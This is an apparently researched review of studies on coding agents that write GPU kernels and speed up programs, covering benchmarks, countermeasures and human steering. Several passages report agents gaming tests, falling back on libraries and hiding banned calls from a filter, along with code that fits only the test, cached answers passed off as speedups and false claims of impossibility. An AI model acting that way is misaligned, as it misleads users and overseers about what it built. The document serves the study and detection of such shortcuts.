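This figure pools seven models and includes some honest numerical errors, so it isn't a rate of cheating. GPT-5.5, for example, used a formula for variance that is accurate enough for small numbers but loses precision with larger ones. Zhang and colleagues report how many problems each model solved under the stricter tests and how fast its correct kernels were, but not how often it took shortcuts.

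| Model | Problems solved | Average speed (PyTorch = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 0.60 |

A problem counted as solved if one of five kernels was sound, so a model could score high and still take several shortcuts. GPT-5.5's average speed was 0.88, but would have been 1.43 under the original rules. Most of that drop occurred because Zhang and colleagues turned on a faster mode for matrix arithmetic in PyTorch, which made the comparison harder to win, rather than because of shortcuts.

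They then had two models review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both reviewers flagged the same six, and the researchers judged four of these to be real hacks. Such verdicts can be uncertain. For example, Kimi K2.6's kernel, one of the four, matched the entries of a large table with the wrong labels, but the test checked only an average over about a billion entries, which the error barely changed. A programmer could easily make that mistake without thinking about the test.

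### Missing features and false claims of impossibility

Substitution also happens outside kernel work, as the shortcuts in SWE-Marathon showed. Agents also leave out parts of ordinary software. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a software library. Without access to the tests, they built less of it than the request called for. When they could use the tests, they passed by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo program and left the library unused or missing, so there was little or nothing for others to build on.

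Examples can have the same effect as visible tests. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other AI agents from a customer's written requirements and a few sample cases. The final assessment also covered requirements that were in the text but not in the samples. Builds that scored 90 or more at the end of development averaged 9.9 on the final cases. Some of that drop may come from misunderstanding rather than skipping work, but a customer who tried only the samples would not have noticed either problem.

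The tests that agents write can make a gap harder to see. Programmers often replace a real component with a stand-in, called a mock, to test another part by itself. A test that uses a mock can pass even when the real component does nothing. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36 percent of the test changes that agents commit add mocks, compared with 26 percent of other test changes. A mock in a test doesn't by itself mean that a feature is missing.

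An agent can also drop a requirement by declaring it impossible, as in the shared-directory run, or by citing a hardware limit that doesn't exist. The user then knows the requirement is unmet but may give up on it for a false reason.

Researchers have more closely studied the opposite error, in which an agent claims success on an impossible task. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that any success reported on such a task must involve a shortcut, since no valid solution exists. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to make these tasks in bulk by removing the tools that every successful run of a task used. Running each task with those tools would show how often agents wrongly call it impossible, and running it without them would show how often they wrongly claim success. Published rates for false claims of impossibility are hard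 to find.

### Why agents substitute

One explanation is that training rewards any answer that passes. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. If the score depends only on the output, calling PyTorch earns full marks with little risk of a bug. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports this shortcut during training, along with kernels that the program never ran or whose results it discarded. Training can therefore reward substitution, but that doesn't establish where released models learned it, and Yang and Zhang's groups tested only finished models. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with a check for library calls and one without, and give both the same new tasks.

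Another possibility is that the instruction was ambiguous. A library call is a reasonable answer to a request for fast, correct code. If ambiguity was the cause, an explicit ban should stop the agent from using one. Hari, Balaji and colleagues tested this at NVIDIA in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026), using GPT-5-mini on 59 KernelBench problems. The agent started from a file that called PyTorch and had 40 attempts per problem to replace the call with a fast kernel. The researchers ran four versions of the agent, first with the ordinary prompt and then with added clauses against relying solely on PyTorch and against gaming the test.

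| Attempts flagged, by version of the agent | PyTorch only, ordinary prompt | PyTorch only, explicit ban | Gaming, ordinary prompt | Gaming, explicit ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 113 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| With a simpler kernel language | 345 | 51 | 50 | 95 |
| With guidance on speed limits | 15 | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| With both | 63 | 26 | 35 | 19 |

Attempts that used only PyTorch fell from 536 to 95 in total, so a clearer instruction would have prevented most of them. Cases of gaming, such as skipping a step or returning a fixed answer, rose from 97 to 126. They increased in two versions and decreased in the other two, and with one run per prompt, the overall increase may be chance. But the ban on gaming clearly didn't work as well as the ban on PyTorch.

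*Xe-Forge*, a 2026 Intel paper by Spoczynski, Fleischer and colleagues, describes models that got around a ban on PyTorch functions by writing the calls in a disguised form that a simple text filter missed. Ambiguity can't explain this either, because an agent that believed the calls were allowed would have had no reason to disguise them. The paper doesn't report which models did this or how often.

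The agent may also have judged the task infeasible or not known how to do it. If so, fallbacks should become more common as problems get harder, and Hari and colleagues found that they did. At least one attempt relied on PyTorch alone in 12 of the 32 single-operation problems, 14 of the 19 that combine several operations, and all 8 of the most complex ones. In KernelBench-Verified, however, the failures on altered inputs were concentrated among the simplest problems. The two kinds of shortcut therefore probably have different causes. An agent falls back on a library when it can't write the kernel, but it can write code that fits only the test when the test has a gap, which is easiest to find in a simple operation.

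If agents lack knowledge, supplying it should also reduce fallbacks. Yang and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max 298 example kernels, 244 documents on optimisation, and a procedure for measuring and improving their code. They tested three operations at one size each. In Qwen's code, FlyDSL's share of GPU time rose from 0, 0 and 14 percent to nearly 100, 99 and 87 percent. Opus had fallen back on PyTorch for one of the three operations, and there FlyDSL's share rose from zero to nearly 100 percent.

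These models could evidently write the kernels once they had something to work from. But the new procedure also required the agent to produce a correct version in FlyDSL before trying to speed anything up, so firmer instructions may partly explain the success. Researchers would need to see the agent's reasoning when it switched to PyTorch to tell whether it didn't know how to write the kernel or had concluded that nobody could.

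These explanations are compatible. A model with no example to follow still has to submit something, its training may have taught it that a library call is acceptable, and a loose prompt doesn't rule one out. One experiment could estimate how much each factor contributes by giving agents the same tasks with and without an explicit ban on library calls, and with and without an example kernel. Fallbacks that disappeared with the ban alone would suggest an ambiguous prompt, while those that disappeared only with the example would suggest missing knowledge. Any that remained despite both would be the best candidates for a habit learned in training. Recording each agent's final report would also show how many fallbacks it concealed.

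### What the countermeasures catch and what they cost

Unchecked shortcuts can badly distort results. In one of Hari and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's kernels were on average 2.85 times as fast as PyTorch, but accepting every submission would have raised the figure to 5.34. Once an agent had found a shortcut, it tended to keep using it in later attempts at the same problem.

The surest way to enforce a ban on libraries is to check what the finished program runs, since an agent can disguise the source code. Hari and colleagues used a profiler, a tool that records every kernel the GPU executes, and rejected an attempt if every kernel name belonged to a known library. An agent could pass this check by adding one trivial kernel of its own. Yang and colleagues' measure is harder to fool because it counts the time spent in each kind of code.

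A ban also rejects useful programs. Hari and colleagues accept that the PyTorch-only solutions were valid programs, and excluding them cut GPT-5-mini's average speedup in one version from 2.28 to 1.27. A user who only wanted a fast program would have been better off with the fallbacks. KernelBench-Verified is more lenient and lets kernels call NVIDIA's matrix library. Its PyTorch baseline now uses the same fast arithmetic, so the call alone no longer looks like an improvement.

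Physics provides another check, often called a speed-of-light limit. A kernel can't finish before the chip has done the necessary arithmetic and moved the necessary data, so its shortest possible running time is

$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{F}{P}, \frac{B}{W}\right)$$

where F is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the number the chip can do per second, B is the number of bytes to move, and W is the number of bytes the memory can move per second. The ReLU problem has about 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each. Reading and writing them all moves 12.9 GB, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the GPU that Zhang and colleagues used. For a kernel 374 times as fast as PyTorch to respect that limit, PyTorch would have to take a full second.

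Hari and colleagues flagged any kernel whose runtime was more than 10 percent below the limit. The check requires estimating how much work each problem takes, which depends on the precision of the arithmetic. They assumed 16-bit numbers to avoid flagging kernels that legitimately used lower precision. The check rarely flagged anything, because most shortcuts weren't fast enough to break the limit. It can't catch an ordinary PyTorch fallback, because the fallback does the full calculation.

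Hidden inputs catch code that works only on the test inputs, but they can also reject good code. Fast kernels often depend on knowing the exact dimensions of their input. One of GPT-5.5's kernels ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch partly because it assumed exactly 64 channels. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the input values but kept the dimensions, so this check misses shortcuts that rely on dimensions. They eliminated the four remaining hacks by having the models write new kernels without seeing the test inputs or dimensions, but that also withholds information a fast kernel needs. Hidden inputs, like any hidden test, work best when the agent gets no feedback from them.

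Spoczynski and colleagues avoid the library problem by restricting what the model can edit. Their system lets it change the body of a kernel and some tuning settings, but not the surrounding program that supplies inputs and runs the code, so the model cannot send the work to PyTorch. This restriction also means the system can only improve a kernel that already works, and the researchers had to get their starting kernels from another system.

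Even then, it can be unclear what counts as a shortcut. Spoczynski and colleagues report a 62-fold speedup on a KernelBench problem that multiplies two matrices and then applies several steps. Those steps cancel out, so the answer is zero for every input. A program that skips the multiplication and returns zeros is correct on every hidden input and calls no library. It would run faster than a limit calculated from the listed steps allows, but it would satisfy a user who cared only about the answer. Both Zhang's and Hari's groups left the problem out of their results.

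## Correct code that is not fast enough

A program can correctly do everything the user asked for and still be too slow to use. For example, SQLite worked when built with Carlini's compiler, but it ran far more slowly than when built with GCC.

### Why a passing test doesn't help with speed

A failing test shows an agent which input gives the wrong result, and often the line where the program went wrong. When a database query takes nine seconds, the timing alone doesn't show whether the cause is a slow sorting routine, a needless copy of the data, a bad compiler setting or a queue of requests waiting for one file. An agent fixing errors can also stop when the tests pass, but after it doubles a program's speed, the timing doesn't show whether the program could be ten times as fast.

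Programmers usually use a profiler to look for the bottleneck, the part that limits the speed of the whole program. One common kind of profiler interrupts the program about a hundred times a second and records which function is running. If 80 of 100 samples show the same function, it takes roughly 80 percent of the time.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, shows how much depends on choosing the right part:

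$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + \frac{f}{s}}$$

If a part of a program takes a share f of the runtime and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Suppose an agent makes a function ten times as fast, but the function takes only 5 percent of the runtime. Then S is 1/(0.95 + 0.005), or about 1.047, so the program is less than 5 percent faster. Even deleting the function would raise S to only 1.053. Doubling the speed of a part that takes 80 percent of the runtime would make the program 1.67 times as fast.

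Every improvement also changes each part's share of the runtime. After that last change, the part takes 67 percent of the runtime instead of 80, so an agent has to measure again before deciding what to work on next.

### Thirty-two scientific programs

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on speeding up 32 working scientific programs. The tasks, such as simulating the flow of air around a wing section, come from supercomputing competitions and were scaled down to fit on one machine. Each agent had eight hours per program and could change the source code, compiler settings and supporting libraries. It could also run, as often as it liked, a public test that checked the output and, for most programs, showed how the speed compared with the original. A private verifier then timed the final version on inputs that were often larger or newly generated.

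For a program with correct output, the score is the fraction of the original runtime that the agent saved:

$$r = \max\left(0, 1 - \frac{T}{B}\right)$$

T is the runtime of the agent's version and B is that of the original. A program that is twice as fast as the original scores 0.5, and one that is ten times as fast scores 0.9. A program with wrong output scores zero, as does a correct program that is no faster.

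Of the 512 results, 472 (92 percent) were correct, but the agents' average scores ranged from 25.5 to 67.4 percent. The table shows how many of the 32 programs each of seven of the 16 agents made at least 1.25, 2 and 10 times as fast.

| Agent | Score | 1.25 times | 2 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 32 | 23 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 25 | 16 | 3 |
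| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 24 | 17 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 22 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The number of programs an agent gets right barely helps predict its rank. GPT-6.1 Terra got all 32 programs right but scored lower than Kimi K3, which got four wrong. Every program could be made at least 1.25 times as fast, because Sonnet 5.5 did so. The 14 agents ranked below the two Claude models missed that speedup on 125 of their 412 correct programs.

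The strongest agents are therefore good at this work, though the score doesn't show how good. Liu and colleagues compared each program with its starting version, not the fastest possible one, so 67.4 percent doesn't mean Sonnet 5.5 missed a third of the available gain. Some of the largest gains also depended on the task. In three runs, GPT-6 Astra sped up a program based on HPCG, a standard supercomputer test, by a factor of 29 to 37, but the equations in that task happen to allow a direct solution.

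The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Anthropic's safety system stopped three of Opus 5.5's runs because it classed them as cybersecurity or biology work. These runs count as zeros, but the model scored 65.6 percent on the other 29 programs. Most agents ran only once per program, and GPT-6 Astra's three runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so a gap of a few points may be chance. The study included neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra.

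### Changes that depend on one another

Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one part of a program leaves the time for the others unchanged. Real programs often violate this assumption. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this by rerunning two programs that agents had submitted.

One was GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules. The agent had changed only the settings for building and running it. With four combinations of these settings, it always produced correct results, but its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times the original. The fastest combination used AVX2, a set of processor instructions that handle several numbers at once, and four threads, which let four processor cores share the work. With AVX2 and a single thread, the program ran at 0.71 times the original speed, so an agent that tried only that combination might conclude that AVX2 slowed the program.

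The other was QiboTN, which simulates quantum circuits. The agent sent more of the circuits to a faster simulator and postponed loading some large mathematical libraries until the program needed them. Without the first change, postponing the libraries made the program only 1.01 times as fast, because the slower simulator needed them anyway. With the faster simulator in place, the program never had to load them, and postponing them made it 6.4 times as fast. The two changes together made the program nearly ten times as fast, which implies a speedup of about 1.5 times from the new simulator alone. An agent that tests one change at a time and keeps only those that help would discard the postponed loading if it tried that first.

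From a reviewed sample, Liu and colleagues estimate that in 52 percent of 480 runs, the speed or correctness of an optimisation depended on the build settings, the run settings or which code the program executed. In one run, an agent's parallel version of a fluid simulator took 11 minutes with the default number of threads, which was based on the host machine's 192 processors, but 1.5 seconds with four threads. In another, an agent sped up a matrix routine and then discovered that the finished program was unchanged because it called a different routine.

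The 480 runs came from five lower-scoring agents on an earlier version of the benchmark, so the estimate may not hold for Sonnet 5.5. These agents tuned the build settings in only 40 of 476 submissions, but doing so more often would probably have helped little outside GROMACS. A standard set of build and run settings, applied without editing any source code, made only GROMACS more than 1.25 times as fast. For eight other programs, the compiler's highest optimisation level changed the numerical results too much to pass.

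### Finding the bottleneck

Many large applications consist of separate services that exchange messages over a network, and a delay in one can make all the others wait. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find such delays. Its benchmark, MicroPerf-Bench, contains 65 slowed-down versions of seven open-source applications. In one version, the researchers split a banking application's transfer code into four services, which added four network calls to each transfer.

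They inserted the faults themselves because real ones were hard to find. More than 10,000 saved changes to 12 open-source projects yielded only 15 usable fixes. The inserted faults seem realistic, since reviewers asked to tell them from real ones were right 47.2 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

The score is the share of the lost speed that an agent recovers:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{L_{\text{slow}} - L_{\text{agent}}}{L_{\text{slow}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

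L is the average time to answer a request. If a fault raises it from 100 to 300 milliseconds and the agent brings it down to 200, the score is 50. Changes that break a feature score zero, as do forbidden shortcuts such as removing security checks or adding hardware.

Zhang and colleagues ran GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in each of three harnesses, three times on every system, for a total of 1,755 runs. The best combination, GLM-5.2 in the OpenHands harness, recovered 42.0 percent of the lost speed on average. The study did not test the strongest closed models. In Accelerate Bench, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 34.0 and 37.9 percent, little more than half of Sonnet 5.5's score.

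More than half of the runs (982) scored zero. In 48.7 percent of these, the agent's changes broke nothing and followed the rules but did not make the application faster. The same was true of 67.6 percent of the zero-scoring runs by GLM-5.2, the best-performing model.

In one of these runs, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the right code but missed the bottleneck. In an application for film reviews, a lock allowed only one request at a time to make five reads from a store of recent data. Each read was quick, but under heavy traffic the requests queued behind the lock, and the application became 141 times slower. The agent sensibly merged seven network calls into one. It also looked at the lock but left it alone, writing that "the 5 individual gets are cheap". Requests still took about six seconds, and the run scored zero.

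Earlier agents had the same difficulty within a single codebase. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) found that they missed much of the speedup experts had achieved, because they edited the wrong file or function. In everyday projects, agents also seem to favour faults a programmer can spot by reading the code. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 27 percent of the performance problems they fix involve repeated computation, and their most common remedy is to store a result and reuse it, which they do in 20 percent of fixes. A programmer would not have spotted the lock or the thread settings by reading the code.

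### Optimising C programs and compilers

Some bottlenecks come from a mismatch between a program and the processor it runs on. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes 12 tasks built from C programs with such problems. Some programs had poor compiler settings or didn't use instructions that process several numbers at once. Others scattered their data through memory, so the processor kept waiting for it.

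The seven agents, which used models from the first half of 2026, often achieved large speedups. GPT-5.5 in the OpenCode harness averaged 9.2 times the original speed over 11 tasks. But results for the same task varied widely. Claude Opus 4.7 sped up a text-processing program by a factor of 23.5 in OpenCode and 1.04 in Claude Code. No agent was fastest on more than four tasks. Cui and colleagues ran each agent once per task, so a difference like this could come from the harness or from luck. They also discarded or reran several results because the agents had exploited the benchmark, in one case to get an apparent speedup of 110 times.

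Compiler developers face a harder version of the problem because any rule they add has to work for every program the compiler translates. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied peephole optimisations in LLVM, which replace a short sequence of instructions with a more efficient one that has the same effect. They took 19 improvements that LLVM's developers had made, restored the code to its state just before each, and gave agents the original reports and parts of LLVM's contributor guide.

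One report concerned code that shifts the binary digits of the number 4 to the right by x places and keeps only the last digit. In binary, 4 is 100, so the last digit is 1 only when x is 2. The compiler can therefore replace both steps with a check of whether x equals 2. The human developer wrote a rule that covered all powers of two, a second family of numbers that includes 15, and both kinds of right shift. Codex's rule covered only powers of two and one kind of shift, so it handled the reported example correctly but would leave many related cases unoptimized.

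Xu and colleagues checked every rule on up to 1,000 variations of the developers' test programs, using a formal verification tool to check correctness and a model of the processor to estimate speed. GPT-5.4 did best on safety. For 79 percent of the tasks, at least one of its three attempts was correct and made none of the variations slower. Far fewer rules were also at least as good as the human-written rule on every variation. Gemini 3 Flash did best on this measure, succeeding at least once in three attempts on 42 percent of the tasks, or in 28 percent of attempts counted separately.

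Overly narrow rules were the most common fault, affecting 9 to 13 of the 19 tasks depending on the model. In four to six tasks, each model also got wrong a condition that many LLVM rules require. A replacement usually helps only if the compiler can then delete the original instruction. If another part of the program still uses that instruction, the compiler has to keep both, and the "optimised" program does more work.

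The comparison with human developers is strict because one slower variation out of a thousand counts as a failure. The developers' rules made some variations slower in 9 of the 19 tasks. Overall, Gemini 3 Flash improved about as many variations as the developers did, 16.5 percent compared with 16.4 percent. The study used small or older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no rerun with current models appears to have been published.

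### Knowledge, measurement or search

An agent may fail to speed up a program because it doesn't know the right technique, because it hasn't measured where the time goes, or because it stops searching too soon or throws away a useful change. The studies above suggest all three causes, but a few experiments provide better evidence because they changed one condition at a time.

Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main reason agents' programs are slow. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) gave three open-weight models guides to the programming languages they were using for small numerical programs. Over 20 comparisons, programs written with a guide were on average 1.05 times as fast as those written without one (95 percent interval 0.99 to 1.11), so any benefit was small. The agents evidently knew a good deal already, since even without the strongest closed models,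 their programs were up to five times as fast as those from automatic parallelising compilers.

Knowledge seems to matter more when the material is unfamiliar, as in Yang and colleagues' tests with FlyDSL. The mistakes in LLVM also look partly like gaps in specialist knowledge, although the agents had parts of the contributor guide available. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the mistake with the lock, because the agent had found the lock but misjudged how much it mattered.

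Better measurement has clearer benefits. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.7-Max in Claude Code a tool that put the application under load and traced where requests spent their time. Its average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7. The higher score comes from a single run, but the three runs without the tool all scored between 37.9 and 40.2. On a hotel-booking system, the agent had scored zero in two of three earlier runs because it had judged from the code that network calls were the main problem. With the tool, it compared two versions under load and measured 22.2 seconds for one and 10.8 milliseconds for the other. That led it to the real cause, a shared database, and it scored 88.8. However, scores fell on two of the seven applications.

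*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effect of measuring from the effect of making more attempts. It used GPT-5.1 on two sets of tasks from real Python projects that human experts had already sped up. The table shows how often the agent achieved at least 95 percent of the expert's speedup without taking a shortcut.

| Setup | First set (102 tasks) | Second set (100 tasks) |
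|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 19.6% | 26% |
| Instructions on how to use a profiler | 16.7% | 44% |
| Up to five rounds, with timings | 29.4% | 46% |
| Five rounds, with timings and test results | 20.6% | 46% |
| Five rounds, with timings and profiler results | 34.4% | 57% |
| Five rounds, with all three | 39.2% | 74% |

Making the agent continue after its first working version greatly improved results on both sets. Adding profiler results raised scores by another 5 points on one set and 11 on the other, though the 5-point gain is only five tasks and could be chance. Telling the agent how to use a profiler didn't help on the first set, where the most effective changes were often in C or another low-level language. The agent did much better when the harness ran the profiler itself and returned a short summary after every attempt.

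In one of these tasks, the agent had to speed up text replacement in NumPy, a library for numerical work. Its first two versions were 1.40 and 2.36 times as fast as the original. The profiler then showed that the program still spent much of its time creating a separate object for every piece of text. The agent could only fix this by rewriting that part in C, which made its third version 5.56 times as fast as the original. The profiler next showed a function that repeatedly measured the length of each text, and removing it raised the speedup to 5.87. A fifth version was slightly slower, so the harness kept the fourth. Python's built-in profiler can't profile inside C code, so it wouldn't have shown where most of the time went. An agent in the standard harness stopped after its first improvement.

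The speed measurement also has to be sound. When Deng and colleagues gave the agent average times over repeated runs, 18 of its best results on the second set were shortcuts, most of which saved an answer from the first run and reused it. Timing only the first run cut the number of shortcuts to three.

Other evidence that measuring speed helps is weaker. Budanaz and colleagues found that when agents couldn't check their programs' speed, the programs ran about 0.88 times as fast as those written by agents that could check and resubmit freely. In Liu and colleagues' 480 runs, agents that never timed or profiled their program made it at least 1.25 times as fast in 11.5 percent of cases, compared with 44.6 percent for agents that used a profiler. But stronger models may measure more, and some programs are easier to time, which could explain some of this difference. After adjustment for model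 and task, the estimated benefit of timing alone was 4.4 points of score, with an interval from −4.0 to 12.8, which is compatible with no effect.

More searching helps too, if the agent can build on earlier attempts. Deng and colleagues also ran the standard harness five times from scratch and used the hidden tests to pick the best result. Even with this unfair advantage, the harness matched the experts on only 26.5 percent of the first set, at nearly four times the cost of five connected rounds. Cui and colleagues had agents write a summary when they stopped, then started a new session from the summary and the improved code. The second session made the program faster in all eight trials, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48. They didn't test whether the first agent would have done as well with the extra time, but it had clearly stopped while improvements were still possible.

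A comparison across models also suggests that the difficulty lies in search. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, looked at ten publicly available sets of solutions to 450 tasks. At least one of the ten solutions matched or beat the expert's on 384 tasks, and at least one was faster than the original code on 449. For most tasks, some model could therefore find the necessary techniques, even though a single agent often missed them. The count is generous because it takes the best of ten results after the fact, and it doesn't rule out that each model knew different things. It also includes only tasks where the expert's speedup held up on four types of machine, which in one benchmark was just 39 of 102.

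In these experiments, measurement and search explain more of the agents' shortfall than general programming knowledge does. The two are hard to separate because an agent needs measurements to decide which attempts to keep. But access to timings can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 5.5 made all 32 programs in Accelerate Bench at least 1.25 times as fast, while Hy3 did so for only 12 with the same harness, tests and eight hours. None of the experiments gave Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 a better profiler, more rounds or extra documentation, so it isn't known which of these would help the strongest agents most.

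## What human steering supplies

When an agent stalls, a person can often get it moving again with a short message. This kind of steering can add four things, and the table gives an example of each for an agent trying to make a database survive a power cut.

| What the person adds | Example |
|---|---|
| Information | "This disk reports a write as finished before the data is safe." |
| A decision about what is wanted | "Losing the last second of writes is acceptable." |
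| A check on a claim | "You say the data survives. Did you cut the power during a write?" |
| A direction to look in | "Could the delay be somewhere other than the log file?" |

A search tool can supply information in place of a human, and a test can check a claim, so Carlini was steering in advance when he built tests for the C compiler. Decisions about what is wanted have to come from the user, and agents often don't ask for them. Direction is harder to replace, because someone or something has to notice that the agent is looking in the wrong place.

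### An unsteered agent that stalled at half speed

*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a steered and an unsteered agent on the same task. Each had to write a GPU kernel for attention, the calculation in which a language model relates each token to the others. The kernel had to be at least as fast as FlashAttention-3, a leading attention kernel for NVIDIA's Hopper chips, in 26 configurations. It could not use the libraries programmers normally use for such work.

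The unsteered agent, Arsenal, got far more help from its harness than most agents do. At each step, the harness picked one of 16 optimisations to try, based on the profiler's diagnosis of the slowest configuration. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote a new version of the kernel in a fresh session. Its prompt contained the diagnosis, extracts from manuals and other kernels, and notes from earlier steps. Reference material made up 37 percent of a typical prompt. The harness tested the new version and kept it only if the slowest configuration had improved by more than 3 percent.

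Arsenal ran for 133 steps, which took 62 hours and cost $660. The kernel it kept was on average 0.48 times as fast as FlashAttention-3, and the best one it tried reached 0.50. Arsenal made no progress after step 35, although 132 of its 133 versions gave correct results. The harness accepted a new version from step 112, but the code was identical to the version from step 104. Arsenal had measured that code 54 times, and one result happened to be high enough for the harness to accept it.

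One reason for the stall was a false entry in Arsenal's memory file. According to the entry, one configuration could not be improved further because each of the chip's processors has only 65,536 registers, the small, fast storage where a GPU's threads keep the numbers they are working on. FlashAttention-3 runs the same configuration on the same chip without hitting that limit. Because every step began a new session, the model inherited the conclusion without the reasoning behind it, much as the agents in Liu's text games inherited guesses from one another's notes.

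Oliaro and colleagues also point out that Arsenal's diagnostic tools all examined only the kernel, so they could not find time lost in the program that launches it. This limitation can explain only a small part of the gap. When the steered agent fixed such a problem, its code went from 1.02 to 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. Arsenal's code would have had to double in speed to catch up.

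The harness's rules probably mattered more. A thorough redesign often makes a kernel slower before it makes it faster, and the harness rejected any version that wasn't an immediate improvement. It started new branches when progress stopped, but 36 of the 37 branches began from the same earlier version.

### Forty messages and two doubtful limits

The steered agent, KernelSeek, was a general-purpose coding agent with a simple harness that only tested and timed its kernels. It could use a profiler and other ordinary developer tools, but nobody selected reference material for it. A computer systems expert sent it 40 messages, 17 of them questions.

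On Arsenal's own test and the same machine, KernelSeek reached 0.96 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 after 21 hours and 1.13 times after 68. The agent was idle for nearly 27 of those 68 hours. KernelSeek matched or beat FlashAttention-3 in 22 of the 26 configurations, while Arsenal did so in none.

The last big gain came after the person questioned a limit the agent had claimed. By then KernelSeek was slightly faster than FlashAttention-3 on average but still slower in some configurations, which the agent attributed to a "genuine ceiling" under the rules of the test. The person asked why FlashAttention-3 could be fast under the same rules.

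The agent then measured the CPU program that prepares the inputs and starts the kernel on the GPU. It could have done this at any time. Before every call, the program spent 2 to 5 microseconds filling an array with values. That delay is noticeable because FlashAttention-3 finishes many short calls in about 40 microseconds, but a profiler that only measures the kernel can't show it. Removing the step raised the average speed from 1.02 to 1.13.

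In another session, the agent was working on attention with vectors of 256 numbers and had reached 0.84 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. It concluded that the kernel needed too many registers to run any faster. A second model, which judged whether the agent had met its goal, accepted this explanation twice. The person asked, "Is this really a register floor?" The agent then rewrote that part of the kernel, reached about 0.95 times FlashAttention-3's speed, and noted that its earlier conclusion had been wrong.

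The agent exaggerated the register limit, but it had some grounds for its conclusion. Three smaller changes had already failed, and registers still limit the finished kernel, which runs at 0.94 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 in this case.

The whole project, which also covered FlashAttention-4 and NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, took 16 sessions. The agent made 11,532 tool calls and received 162 human messages, about one for every 71 calls. Most messages were a sentence or two long, but the expert also had to follow the work closely to know when to send them.

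In the nine sessions with detailed logs, the agent claimed a limit or an impossibility 126 times. Oliaro and colleagues don't report how many of these claims were false, but each time someone had to decide whether to believe the agent. In the same sessions, the agent formally asked the person 35 questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current result or stop.

### Was direction what was missing?

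Oliaro and colleagues conclude that agents lack direction rather than information. They report that every large gain followed a question that either moved the agent to a different part of the system or rejected a supposed limit, and that none followed a message containing new information.

The comparison with Arsenal is weak evidence for this. Each agent ran only once, and KernelSeek had spent the previous two days on a similar set of attention tests. KernelSeek also ran in a different program, Cursor, whose logs don't record which model it used. It worked in one long session, while Arsenal started fresh at every step. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. The person steering was also an expert who knew which measurement to ask for and when.

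The individual turning points are better evidence, because each links a question to a measurement and a result. One of the authors labelled the messages after the kernels were finished, so the categories may reflect what the team already believed. The published categories also cover only the questions, so they don't show how much information was in the 58 instructions, the largest group of messages.

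Much of what Oliaro and colleagues call direction also checked a claim. They sorted 56 questions into eight categories. By the definitions used here, 38 of the questions mainly tested something the agent believed, such as whether a speedup was just noise, whether the tests covered enough cases, or whether a limit was real. Only 12 mainly asked where the remaining gap was or what else the agent could try.

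Arsenal's own notes also support this. In its summary at step 112, the model named a complete redesign as the only way forward and described broadly the kind of design that KernelSeek eventually built. It rejected the idea as "outside this branch's mandate and measured to lose". The model had therefore already identified the approach, but it needed someone to question the measurement and decide that a redesign was allowed.

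Other messages to KernelSeek also settled what the person wanted. One told the agent that two slow cases mattered, which a profiler could not have shown. The agent had stopped work while these cases, which used a compact number format, ran at 0.20 and 0.34 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. After the person replied that "this is not a rare corner", the agent raised them to 0.66 and 0.77.

### When information helps

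Information can help a great deal when it fits the problem. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 26 GPU kernels with and without a description of an expert's design. The descriptions covered the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques, but left out the expert's code and exact settings. In one task, the kernel had to update large matrices (4,096 by 11,008) five times in a row. The description explained how to combine several updates using smaller square matrices and change the large ones only twice.

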